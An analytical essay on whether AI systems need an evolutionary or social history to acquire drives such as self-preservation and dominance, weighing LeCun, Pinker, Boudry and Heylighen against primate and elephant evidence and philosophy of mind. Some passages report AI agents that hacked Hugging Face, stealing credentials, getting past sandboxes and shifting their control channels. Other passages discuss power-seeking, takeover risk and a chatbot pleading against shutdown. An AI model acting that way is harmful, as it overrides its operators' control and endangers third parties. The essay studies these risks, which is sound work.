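# Does Human-Like Motivation Require a Social and Evolutionary History, and What Follows for AI Risk?

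## The argument and its premises

Some AI researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could take control of the world from people. A long-standing reply is that these researchers confuse intelligence with motivation. People protect themselves, compete for rank and sometimes seize power because natural selection, acting on group-living animals, gave them drives to do so. (A drive is a standing disposition to seek or avoid something, whatever the task at hand.) AI systems have no such ancestry, so on this view they will not share those drives, however capable they become, and an AI takeover is science fiction.

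*Don't Fear the Terminator*, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun published in Scientific American in September 2019, is the best-known statement of the reply. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. They argue that intelligence does not determine what the goal is. Like horns, it is a useful adaptation that does not by itself make an animal want to dominate its neighbours. In living things, evolution joined intelligence to the goals of surviving and reproducing, which even the simplest organisms have as instincts. AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence is not tied to survival and "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

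Zador and LeCun also explain why people make this mistake so easily. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, so intelligence and dominance look inseparable to us. They suggest that a species descended from elephants or orangutans might not have linked the two. They expect armies to use AI as a weapon, and they expect AI to put people out of work and perhaps widen inequality, but they rule out a takeover that no human intended. They write that even in a world war fought by robots, people would be giving the orders.

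### From survival to social rank

The 2019 article argues mainly from survival, claiming that without natural selection there is no survival instinct, and therefore no impulse to dominate. LeCun later put more emphasis on social life. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta (formerly Facebook), he linked the desire to dominate to species that are both social and hierarchical, and gave orangutans as an example of a clever species without it. He told the Financial Times, as Business Insider reported, that intelligence and a desire to dominate are not linked even among humans.

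The two explanations differ in scope. Selection favours staying alive in every species, solitary or social, but only some species live in hierarchies. An animal could have a strong survival drive and no interest in rank, which is roughly how LeCun sees the orangutan. The claim that AI would lack a drive for self-preservation therefore has to rest on the absence of natural selection, while the claim that it would lack ambition can also rest on the absence of a social life.

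LeCun also makes a claim about design that goes beyond the argument from history. In a post that Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes, he wrote that evolution hardwired people for both dominance and submission, and that AI assistants will get only the drive to submit. In another post, which The Decoder's *'Apex species'* summarises, he said humans will remain on top because they set the agenda, and compared AI to a brilliant staff member who has no wish to run the office. If the argument from history is right, an AI will lack a drive to dominate by default, but it will have a drive to submit only if somebody builds one. LeCun told TIME that engineers would wire in objectives so that the system, by construction, could not produce an output that violated them. He thought designing such guardrails would be somewhat like drafting laws for people.

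LeCun held the same view in 2026. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation about AI and science, he describes future AI systems as diligent research assistants, possibly smarter than the scientists they work for, and adds that "we will still be their boss". That July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, and he blamed the badly designed sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them) rather than the agents' motives.

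### Pinker's version

The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same case a year before Zador and LeCun, in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science essay taken from his book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker argues that people who fear a robot uprising confuse thinking with wanting. Natural selection is competitive, so humans evolved the power to reason alongside goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. Because that combination is specific to how our species evolved, a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos, clever comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat. Pinker also compares artificial intelligence to jet planes, which fly better than eagles without making farmers worry that they will swoop down and take the cattle.

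Pinker separately considers disasters that an AI might cause while pursuing a goal people gave it. For example, an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town to do it. The point about evolved drives does not address this case, because the AI needs no will to power to cause the flood. Pinker instead argues that people would test such a system before giving it control, and that a machine clever enough to do damage on a grand scale would also be clever enough to understand what its users meant. Anyone who wants to dismiss AI catastrophe altogether needs both this argument and the one about evolved drives.

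In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined and replied in writing with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander answered in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and in November Pinker published a longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Others have sided with Pinker and LeCun. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that present AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. Francis Heylighen, a theorist of evolution and complex systems in Brussels, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), reasoning that natural selection never shaped AI to keep itself going.

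### The argument in six steps

None of these writers lays the argument out as a list of premises. Put together, their reasoning comes to something like this:

1. Natural selection and life in society produced human motives.
2. Nothing else produces such motives.
3. AI systems have neither history behind them.
4. So AI systems will lack such motives.
5. An AI catastrophe caused by the AI's own conduct needs such motives.
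6. So the risk of such a catastrophe is small.

"Such motives" means human-like motivation, the motives typical of people, including self-preservation, rivalry, attachment, sympathy and respect for norms. An AI catastrophe is the death or permanent disempowerment of most of humanity through AI. The conclusion covers only catastrophes "caused by the AI's own conduct". A dictator could also cause a catastrophe by using AI to build a plague, but the six steps don't address how likely that is.

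Step 4 follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is offered as evidence for premise 2 but falls well short of establishing it. Showing that natural selection and social life gave people their motives doesn't show that nothing else could produce such motives. Birds can fly because of natural selection, for example, but engineers have also built aircraft that fly.

The published versions are often more cautious than the list. Zador and LeCun write that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", which leaves open whether they might acquire one in some other way. Pinker says a designed intelligence *could* be as selfless as a shmoo, and that no law forces intelligent agents to become conquerors. Statements like these support a modest form of step 4, that intelligence by itself is no reason to expect a craving for power. That rebuts the view that any smart machine must want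 to rule. To conclude that the risk is small, a defender still needs either premise 2 at full strength or some assurance that developers will not give their systems such motives by accident. LeCun offers an assurance of this kind when he claims that engineers will build in submission.

The full-strength version implies that intelligent aliens might well be dangerous, because they too would have evolved, while an equally intelligent machine built by people would pose no such threat. Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich point this out when they describe the optimists' case in *The Selfish Machine* (2025).

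### Three groups of motives and two kinds of goal

Human-like motivation includes survival motives, competitive social motives and cooperative social motives, and an AI might have some of these without the others. Survival motives, such as hunger and the fear of injury or death, concern an individual's own continued existence and what that requires. Competitive social motives set individuals against one another. They include the desire for rank, for revenge and for dominance, which in animal research means priority access to resources or mates, won by force or threat. Cooperative social motives tie individuals together. They include attachment, sympathy, the desire for approval and the motivation to follow norms for their own sake.

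When LeCun and Pinker explain why AI will not attack anyone, they talk almost entirely about survival and competition. But premises 1 to 3 also apply to pleasant motives. If an AI cannot feel rivalry because it has no evolutionary or social past, it cannot feel sympathy either. So if the argument is right, AI would lack a cause of human violence, but also much of what restrains that violence.

A second distinction is between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with another goal. If a woman buys a train ticket because she wants to see her sister, seeing her sister is a final goal and the ticket is an instrumental goal. She would stop caring about the ticket if her sister turned up at her door. The same object can be an instrumental goal for one person and a final goal for another, as money is for most people, who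 want it for what it buys, and for a miser, who wants it for its own sake.

Some people want power for its own sake, and others want it as a means to something else, such as getting a hospital built. Here, "power-seeking" means gaining or keeping the means to control outcomes, whatever the motive. When LeCun and Pinker deny that AI will want to dominate, they mean power as a final goal, or a drive that works like one. Many of their critics mean power as an instrumental goal. These critics rely mainly on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. So when one side says AI will seek power and the other says it won't, they may be talking about different things.

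### Two meanings of "requires"

The claim that human-like motivation requires a social and evolutionary history can also mean two things.

Premise 2 could mean that no other process would in fact produce such motives. This causal reading is the one its wording suggests, and it makes the premise an empirical claim. The claim would be false if an AI system came to protect itself or compete for status through a process that involved neither natural selection nor life in society.

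The other meaning is constitutive. The history is part of what makes something a motive, so nothing without it counts as one. For comparison, a burn from a heat lamp may look the same as sunburn and hurt as much, but it is not sunburn, because sunburn is by definition a burn from the sun. On the constitutive reading, an AI that fought to stay switched on would have something that outwardly resembles a survival motive in every respect but is not one.

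Boudry argues in this second way. He thinks it unfortunate that the word "goal" covers both the drives of evolved creatures, which have a self to preserve, and the narrow targets of digital systems. He uses deception as an example. Biologists rightly describe a moth's wing mimicry as deception, even though the moth knows nothing about it, because the mimicry affects how many copies of the moth's genes survive. When a deployed language model produces a falsehood, whether anyone believes it has no effect on the model's own future propagation, so Boudry calls this the mere appearance of deception. Heylighen draws a similar distinction between the "acquired preferences" he attributes to AI and the "inherent values" he reserves for living things. Both writers also make causal claims, and Boudry accepts that natural selection in the wild, given millions of rounds of reproduction, could eventually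 produce AI systems with drives of their own.

No experiment on AI behaviour could refute the constitutive reading, since its defender can always describe what the machine did as an imitation of a motive. But this reading makes premise 5 harder to defend. "Motive" must have the same sense there as in premise 2, so premise 5 then means that a catastrophe requires a real motive and that an imitation would not be enough. Boudry himself accepts that the appearance of deception can be "worrying enough" where AI systems mimic deceptive humans.

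### What bears on each premise

Most of the AI systems now in dispute are language models, and how developers train them matters to several premises. In pretraining, a large neural network predicts the next word in billions of texts that people wrote, and developers strengthen the connections that led to good predictions. In post-training, they adjust the model's behaviour, partly with sample answers from experts and partly with rewards for outputs that human raters or automatic checks score well, as LeCun and Manyika describe.

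Premise 1, on where human motives come from, falls under biology and anthropology. It depends on how selection produces drives, whether clever animals tend to be domineering, and how human ancestors came to cooperate and follow norms. Because, under the premise, motives come from society as well as selection, it also depends on how much of a person's motivation comes from upbringing.

Language models are the clearest test of premise 2 on its causal reading, because they are trained on text written by people with evolved motives and might pick up something of those motives along with the grammar. On the constitutive reading, the premise depends on whether anything can have goals if its own survival is never at stake, which is a question in philosophy and theoretical biology.

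Premise 3 seems true if "history" means having ancestors who lived on the savannah. It is less obvious if training, or competition between AI products, counts as another kind of natural selection. Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), compares the process to the domestication of animals, where the breeder decides what survives.

Instrumental convergence bears on premise 5, since an agent that gathered power only as a means might not need a human-like drive for it. Accepting step 4 leaves open how a capable agent with neither ambition nor sympathy would behave. Step 6 is a claim about degree. Someone who gives each premise a fair chance of being true, without being sure of any, should still lower their estimate of the risk somewhat. How far depends on how much of the risk they had attributed to human-like motives.

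## How natural selection produces drives, and whether goals need a survival stake

Natural selection favors traits that help animals leave descendants, yet hardly any animal seems to want descendants as such. A thirsty antelope wants water. Suppose that antelopes differ in how hard they search for water when dehydrated, and that their young inherit some of the difference. The harder searchers survive droughts more often and leave more young, so after many generations most antelopes search hard. They search because running low on water puts them in an unpleasant state that ends when they drink, not because they have worked out that water helps them reproduce.

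Heylighen calls a mechanism like thirst a vicarious selector, a term from Donald T. Campbell, who founded evolutionary epistemology, the study of knowledge as a product of selection. Heylighen's example is a poisonous berry that tastes bitter. If animals could not taste the poison, those that ate the berry would die. An animal that tastes the bitterness spits the berry out, so taste stops the harmful action and substitutes for selection by death. Pain does the same for injury, and fear does it for predators. These substitutes make mistakes, since some poisonous fruit is sweet, but lineages that keep making the same fatal mistake die out, and over time new checks are added to the crude old ones.

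Heylighen's simplest case is the membrane of a single cell, which lets in useful molecules and keeps out harmful ones. In chemotaxis, a swimming bacterium that senses food thinning out or poison getting stronger keeps changing direction until conditions improve. An animal that feels pain can pull back from a thorn, and one that can also imagine the pain can see the thorn bush and walk around it. In the most complex case, people picture several possible futures, feel drawn to some and repelled by others, choose one as a goal and plan a route to it. On Heylighen's account, the attraction and repulsion still come from the old drives, even when the plan covers years.

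An animal's "survival instinct" is a large collection of separate drives that often conflict. For example, the crack of a twig can make fear immediately override hunger. An AI might in principle have one such drive, such as an aversion to interruption, without the others.

Selection can happen without cells or DNA. It needs something that keeps whatever does well by some standard and discards the rest. Heylighen himself describes reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the responses that earned them, as a form of vicarious selection. He thinks it produces different results in AI because AI is selected for usefulness to people, whereas organisms were selected for survival and reproduction.

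### What would make a goal the system's own

The discussion so far concerns what causes drives. Heylighen and Boudry also make a claim about what it is to have a goal. They argue, on different grounds, that a machine without a stake in its own survival has no goals in the full sense.

Heylighen starts from autopoiesis, or self-production. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts from food, oxygen and other supplies, and it dies if this process stops. Things can therefore go well or badly for it, and he thinks value originates in that difference. A plant short of water sends its roots deeper, whereas a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. He argues that a language model is like the river. Staff and machinery at the data centre keep the power on, and if the power failed, the model would stop without having done anything to restore it. It produces answers for other people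 rather than producing itself, and any goals it forms are subordinate to its users' goals. Heylighen accepts that a non-biological system could in principle have values, but he thinks nobody is close to building a self-producing system as complex and sensitive as a biological organism.

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that the motivation behind a deep-learning system's work belongs to its user or trainer.

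Boudry bases his argument on replication. In his example, a moth's genes benefit when its mimicry works. He calls the goals of evolved creatures "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives" and contrasts them with programmed goals, which change with the context. He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then vanish. It is hard to say what in such a product would have an interest in surviving.

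The psychologist Michael Tomasello defines agency without mentioning survival. In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) describes agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to do so in the situation at hand, and monitor whether it is working. He argues that some organisms evolved this way because evolution could not prepare them in advance for everything they might meet. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) proposes that humans' animal ancestors had a series of distinct, increasingly complex agent architectures before humans began to act as joint agents. He thinks developers who want more human-like AI could learn from this series.

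In Tomasello's view, evolution explains where the architectures came from, but an animal is an agent because of its architecture. An engineer who copied such an architecture would seem to have built an agent too, whether or not it had a stake in its own survival.

### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers accept that goals require a stake in survival and conclude that engineers should give machines one. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) criticize AI researchers for defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines that practise homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's internal state within the range it needs to survive. Such a machine would have self-preservation as its overarching goal, and signals about its own condition would play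 roughly the role that feelings play in an animal.

Heylighen doubts that a robot body would be enough, because ordinary robots are made of hard, inert material that hardly anything can hurt. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes Man and Damasio's answer to this problem, which is to build robots with soft bodies full of sensors. A cut through the skin would then be a real threat, and the robot would have to find ways of dealing with it. They expect its basic goals to be "organically discovered" along the way. They also see the danger in a clever robot that wants to survive and suggest giving it empathy as well, which the article's author found a bit optimistic.

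Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a very small version of the idea. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, the setting that controls how much the network changes after each example. The digits 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and the digits 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, such as every hundred images, the network could accept or refuse the effect of the digit it had just classified. It tested both rates on its recent images and accepted the change only if accuracy improved. The researchers intended that a network which misread digits would harm its own ability to learn. In the published algorithm, however, the change in the rate depends on the network's guess about the digit rather than the digit itself, so the threat is milder than the description suggests.

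The researchers then repeatedly swapped pairs of labels, so that, for example, every image of a zero would count as a nine. When swaps were rare or absent, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, or one for every hundred images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving.

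That advantage is real, but it may have little to do with having something to lose. In a world that keeps changing, any network that can raise its learning rate has an advantage over one that cannot. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with ADAM, a standard method that adapts the size of a network's learning steps without putting anything at risk. They also used only two simple sets of images.

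Even so, if a stake of this kind is enough, engineers can build one, and a machine can have goals of its own without ancestors. Boudry and Heylighen would presumably reply that having a learning rate at stake is not the same as having a life at stake. They would then have to say what else a machine needs, and their answers would differ, since Boudry looks for replication and Heylighen for self-production.

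### Swampman

Philosophers have a standard test for theories that base the mind on history. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Donald Davidson (1987) imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. Yet Davidson held that Swampman recognises no one and means nothing by the sounds he makes. He cannot mean "house" by the word "house", for instance, because he never learned the word.

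For Davidson, the history that matters is a personal history of learning words in contact with things. He added in a footnote that he was not denying that an artificial object could think. Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history. This version of the claim gives little support to the idea that AI cannot have goals, because a machine could acquire such a history too.

Other theories require an evolutionary history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the best known, by Ruth Millikan, and a similar one by David Papineau. According to Millikan, what a mental state is about depends on what enabled earlier states of that type to help their owners survive and reproduce. According to Papineau, a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. Swampman has no ancestors, so on either theory he has no beliefs or desires,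 and does not want food when he opens the fridge.

The two grounds for the constitutive claim lead to different conclusions about Swampman. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) base a part's biological function on what it currently contributes to keeping the organism going. By that standard, Swampman's heart has a function as soon as it beats, and he has something at stake because he can die of thirst. By Boudry's criterion, which is based on replication over generations, he seems to have nothing at stake.

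Many philosophers find it absurd to deny Swampman a mind. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which the author's colleagues named this example as the main thing that keeps them from accepting history-based theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how defenders reply. Fred Dretske imagined that a storm in a junkyard assembles a perfect copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" does not respond to fuel. He argued that the gauge cannot be failing at its job, because nobody designed it to do anything, even though people would be tempted to call it broken. People's instincts about Swampman, he suggested, may be equally unreliable. Millikan and Karen Neander compare their theories to the discovery that water is H2O, which implies that a liquid with different molecules would not be water, however many people took it for water.

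Suppose these defenders are right, and the lightning had struck a burglar on his way to a job. On the historical theories, his copy would not want the silver or intend to take it, but it would still walk to the same house, force the same window and take the silver.

Another imaginary case makes a similar point about behaviour. Paul Pietroski invented the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a pleasant inner state at the sight of something red. Kimu with the mutation climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This helps them escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks it obvious that these kimu want to see red. On Millikan's theory their inner state represents the absence of snorf, because that was what kept their ancestors alive, and Millikan accepts this result. But if someone planted a red flag among a group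 of snorf, Pietroski argues, the kimu would run to join them. Anyone trying to predict what a kimu will do should therefore ask what its brain responds to now. Its evolutionary history is a useful clue to that but can mislead.

Both examples undermine the inference from "it has no real goals" to "it will not do what something with real goals would do". That inference needs evidence about behaviour, which the constitutive claim does not provide. However, neither example shows that AI systems will behave dangerously. The swamp burglar is a copy of a man whose habits came from evolution and upbringing, and no AI is a copy of anyone in that sense.

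The claim could still matter a great deal for ethics. Heylighen uses it to argue that language models cannot suffer, because a situation can be painful only to something for which it can go badly. Dietrich and colleagues think a machine with a human-like psychology would be able to suffer and would probably fear death, so they object to building one. If a chatbot begs its operators not to switch it off, the answers to such questions determine whether switching it off would wrong anyone, but not whether the chatbot will try to stop them.

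### Goals defined by what they do

Functionalists define mental states by their causal role. Wanting coffee, for example, is roughly whatever state sends a person to the kitchen when she believes there is coffee there. *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes from this that an AI has desires if its internal states play the same role as human desires. The paper treats whether current models have such states as a harder question.

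The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a practical way to approach that question. An observer assumes that a system has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them, then checks whether this assumption predicts what the system does. For example, someone playing chess against a computer does well to assume that it wants to win. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that the usefulness of describing an AI system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. The paper also considers contrary evidence, such as inconsistent answers to different users, which count against a language model having stable beliefs and desires.

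*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several theories of belief and desire to language agents, which are programs built around a language model that store their plans and memories as written text. It concludes that such agents can have both beliefs and desires under a wide range of these theories. One possible exception is psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by the causal roles that scientific psychology identifies in humans, and so might exclude a system whose inner workings are very different from ours.

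Other writers think the intentional stance misleads people about language models. *AI and World Models* (2026) calls it a dangerous instinct to see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an attempt to apply Millikan's theory to the words a model produces. The paper argues that even if the words have meaning in her sense, the model may not have mental states, and it finds no strong evidence of genuine agency.

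These are good reasons not to rely on a model's own statements about what it wants, but they are weaker objections to predicting its behavior by treating it as having goals. An observer who treats a software agent as trying to finish a task might predict that it will look for another route when the first one fails, and can then check whether it does.

Boudry reports a dispute over this point. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended talk of AI systems' drives because people at the leading AI companies find it "useful and predictive". Boudry objects that the group assumes there is no other way to make sense of what AI systems do. He sides with Séb Krier of Google, who doubts that capable AI must be a unified entity with its own drives. Put this way, the disagreement is about how AI systems behave. If their goals are scattered and short-lived, an observer who takes the intentional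 stance will predict their behavior well within a single task but poorly across many.

### Would a goal without a stake last?

Scattered and short-lived goals are what the defenders ought to predict, and the prediction is their best reply to Swampman. Heylighen accepts that language models pick up preferences from text and feedback, but says that these lack the "persistence, flexibility and normative force" of biological values. A thirsty animal that a lion frightens away from a waterhole comes back later, because it is still thirsty. Nothing comparable brings a language model back. Its connections stay fixed after training, and it is active only while it processes an input. If it writes that a remark has upset it, the upset exists only in the record of that conversation and disappears when somebody deletes the record. On this view a system without a stake will let a goal go when circumstances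 change. (Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, on separate grounds to do with the limits of computation.)

Simple mechanisms can produce a good deal of persistence, however. A thermostat will go on correcting the temperature for years with no stake in its own survival, but it cannot detect an open window and shut it. The reply therefore has to be about flexible persistence, which means finding new ways to reach a goal when the old ones stop working.

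Some ability to return to a goal after a drastic change seems possible without a survival stake. Man and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which simulated light-seeking robots adapted after experimenters inverted their field of vision, and found the light again. They insist that these robots had nothing at risk, because the "homeostatic" quantities inside them were arbitrary numbers the designers chose. If so, the robots returned to their goal without being vulnerable in any way. Simulated selection had shaped their controllers, so Boudry could still credit a kind of evolution, but it selected for finding light, and the robots had no survival to care about.

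A reader replying to Boudry cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. By the reader's account, OpenAI's agents stole credentials and moved their control channels from one public service to another over a weekend, without human intervention. That looks like flexible persistence, and it counts against the idea that an AI needs a survival stake to keep going when it meets obstacles. But the agents worked for only a weekend, on an evaluation that people had set them, so the attack is much weaker evidence that an AI would keep a goal across unrelated tasks without being asked to.

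Inconsistency is a weaker sign that a system lacks human-like motivation than it first appears. Boudry treats drives that stay the same across contexts as the mark of evolved creatures, but Heylighen observes that people pursue different and even conflicting aims in different situations, and regards this as a strength. A dieter, for example, may forget the diet when hungry and remember it after dinner. A language model that seems to have different values in different conversations is, to that extent, behaving like a person. Whether it returns to an earlier goal after a distraction is a more telling sign.

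Researchers could test for that directly with an agent that has been pursuing a goal and has no stake in its own survival. They would block its usual route, interrupt it with unrelated work, pass it to a different user and remove the instruction that mentioned the goal. If the agent then did whatever the latest prompt asked and dropped the goal, that would support Heylighen. If it returned to the goal by a new route without being asked, that would count heavily against him. The best comparison would be a matched agent with a built-in stake. The digit experiment cannot provide that comparison because both networks had the same task throughout, and the ordinary network became bad at recognising digits without switching to anything else.

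Any test on today's agents could make the same mistake of confusing the loss of a goal with a lack of skill to pursue it. An agent may abandon a long project because its memory has filled up, which a larger memory would fix. Another of Boudry's readers noted that the length of the tasks agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months. Task length is only a rough guide to persistence. But if agents keep their goals for longer as developers improve their memory and training, without having anything to lose, then the lack of a stake was not why earlier agents gave up.

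## What other animals show about intelligence and dominance

Species differ in how much they compete for rank. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun used this variation to argue that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate. Orangutans live largely alone, they wrote, and the females do not seek dominance, though males "occasionally fight for access to females". Female Asian elephants live in "tightly cooperative groups" with no clear hierarchy and no matriarch. Male elephants live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Zador and LeCun took this to suggest that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

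So the article acknowledges that the males of both species compete, but LeCun's later remark to TIME about orangutans leaves the males out. The link he drew there between dominance and social life also fits badly with the article's account of elephants, in which the less sociable sex fights more.

### Orangutans

Adult male orangutans come in two forms. Flanged males have large cheek pads, called flanges, and a throat sac for long calls that carry more than a kilometre. Unflanged males are sexually mature but have neither. An unflanged male may grow flanges years or even decades later, and the change is permanent.

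Flanged male orangutans mostly avoid one another, and fight when they don't. *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* (Scott, Banes and colleagues, 2024) reports only six interactions between flanged males in 3,434 hours of observation at Gunung Palung in Borneo. The outcomes fitted a stable ranking, but six are too few to establish one. The ranking between flanged and unflanged males is much clearer. When a second male came across a male and female together, he displaced the first male in 60% of cases if the first was unflanged and in 10% if he was flanged. No unflanged male displaced a flanged one.

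Fights were also rare at Tuanan, another Bornean site. *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* (van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 100,000 hours of observation there between 2003 and 2018. Observers saw 132 hostile encounters between two males they could identify. Flanged males consistently displaced unflanged ones, but the dominance order among flanged males kept changing. Fights could still be serious. Eight males grew flanges during the study, and within a year all eight had injuries from fighting, such as fresh facial scars or mutilated fingers.

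The males are competing for very few chances to reproduce, since a female gives birth only about once every seven and a half years. Flanged males get most of those chances. At Tuanan, all ten infants born during the study whose father's form was known had flanged fathers. Scott and colleagues compiled results from five sites, including their own, and found that flanged males had fathered 32 of 46 offspring and unflanged males 11. (The form of the other three fathers was unknown.)

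Rank among the flanged males seems to matter less. Van Noordwijk and colleagues had seen too few fights to rank the Tuanan males, so they used long calls as a sign of a male's confidence. Fathers answered about 9% of the calls they heard nearby and other flanged males about 8%, which is no real difference. But the fathers spent much of their time in the home ranges of the females whose infants they sired. At Gunung Palung, a male called Senja fathered an infant while ranking below Codet, who had no known offspring in the same period.

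Rank appears to matter more on Sumatra, where orangutans spend more time together. According to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans* (Dunkel, Arora and colleagues, 2013), a single dominant flanged male there can stay with a fertile female for weeks and get almost all the matings. A lower-ranking flanged male who calls attracts the dominant male as well as females, and risks being chased off. A Sumatran male may therefore do better to stay small and mobile until he has a chance of taking over. Consistent with this, the researchers identified 14 flanged and 30 unflanged males at Suaq, on Sumatra, compared with 21 flanged and 11 unflanged at Tuanan. They saw one male grow flanges in 58 male-years of observation at Suaq and four in 35 male-years at Tuanan, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). At Ketambe, also on Sumatra, an unflanged male grew flanges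 after an intruder had deposed the dominant male, and then challenged the intruder.

If Dunkel and colleagues are right, competition for rank helps to decide when a male orangutan's body matures. That is hard to square with calling the orangutan a species without a desire to dominate. (Ketambe is also the one site of the five where unflanged males fathered most of the offspring, six of ten. But half of those ten came from families with formerly captive mothers, so it may not be typical of Sumatra.)

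Zador and LeCun are closer to the truth about female orangutans. *The cost of associating with males for Bornean and Sumatran female orangutans* (Kunz, Duvot and colleagues, 2020) reports that females spend 50–80% of their time with only their own young. Females do sometimes compete directly, though. Scientific American's *Deadly Orangutan Attack* describes how the primatologist Anna Marzec saw a female and her male partner in Borneo attack an older female for 33 minutes, and the older female died. Marzec called the male a "hired gun". It was the first lethal attack researchers had seen among orangutans, and those at the site had by then followed females for more than 26,000 hours. One killing in that time is weak evidence of how female orangutans usually behave, but it shows that an animal with a mostly solitary life can recruit an ally against a rival.

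Other writers have used orangutans to argue that male violence is natural. Early field researchers described unflanged males as adolescents who mated by force, in contrast to adult males who courted and fought. Later work found that many unflanged males are fully adult, and that both flanged and unflanged males sometimes force females to mate. Kralick (2026) surveyed 124 publications in *No More Sneaking Around* and found that the old account survives mainly outside primatology, in writing about the evolution of human male aggression. Some descriptions of orangutans support a peaceful picture of apes and others a violent one, so it is better to look at the counts.

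### Elephants

The claim about female Asian elephants has better support. It matches the findings of *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016), which compared females at Uda Walawe National Park in Sri Lanka with female African savannah elephants in the Samburu and Buffalo Springs reserves in Kenya. In six years at Uda Walawe, the researchers recorded 75 interactions with a clear winner among 74 females. The Kenyan data contained 264 such interactions among 66 females, despite fewer hours of observation and a stricter definition that counted only aggression.

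To look for a hierarchy in such thin data, de Silva and colleagues examined trios of elephants. If A beats B and B beats C, a hierarchy implies that A also beats C. If C beats A instead, the trio is circular and has no ranking. Observers rarely saw all three pairs in a trio interact, so the researchers also counted incomplete trios. When one elephant has beaten the other two, the trio will be ranked whichever of those two beats the other. When A has beaten B and B has beaten C, which is called a chain, the trio could still turn out ranked or circular. In Kenya, double winners were more common than expected by chance and chains were less common. In Sri Lanka, the pattern did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.64). The Kenyan pattern remained even when the researchers cut that sample to 75 interactions, so the small size of the Sri Lankan sample probably doesn't explain the difference.

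Female elephants in Sri Lanka do show some ranking by age. Older elephants beat younger ones in 56% of the interactions and lost to them in 19%. In Kenya, older elephants lost to younger ones in only 8%.

De Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to habitat. Uda Walawe gets about 1,510 millimetres of rain a year and Samburu about 350. No wild predator in Sri Lanka seriously threatens an elephant, so a female who would otherwise have to defer to a stronger one can leave and feed elsewhere. In Kenya, food and water are patchier, predators make it riskier to leave the group, and an old female's knowledge is worth more, so a younger one has more reason to stay and put up with low rank.

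Female elephants in Sri Lanka keep splitting up and rejoining, and observers saw adult females alone far more often there than in Kenya. Their hierarchy seems to be weak because their groups are loose. This explanation conflicts with the "tightly cooperative groups" that Zador and LeCun describe. Elephants from unfamiliar groups sometimes fight when they meet.

Zador and LeCun did not mention African elephants, which would have strengthened their main point. African and Asian elephants have similar bodies and diets, but African females have a firm hierarchy and Asian females hardly have one. If rainfall and predators explain this difference, intelligence is not needed to explain it.

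People may be unable to detect elephant rank. Chelliah, a researcher quoted in Mongabay's *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs, strict hierarchies* (2016), pointed out that elephants may establish dominance through scent, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for humans to hear. De Silva and colleagues think a strong hidden hierarchy is unlikely, because females from different social units rarely meet and mostly ignore or avoid one another when they do.

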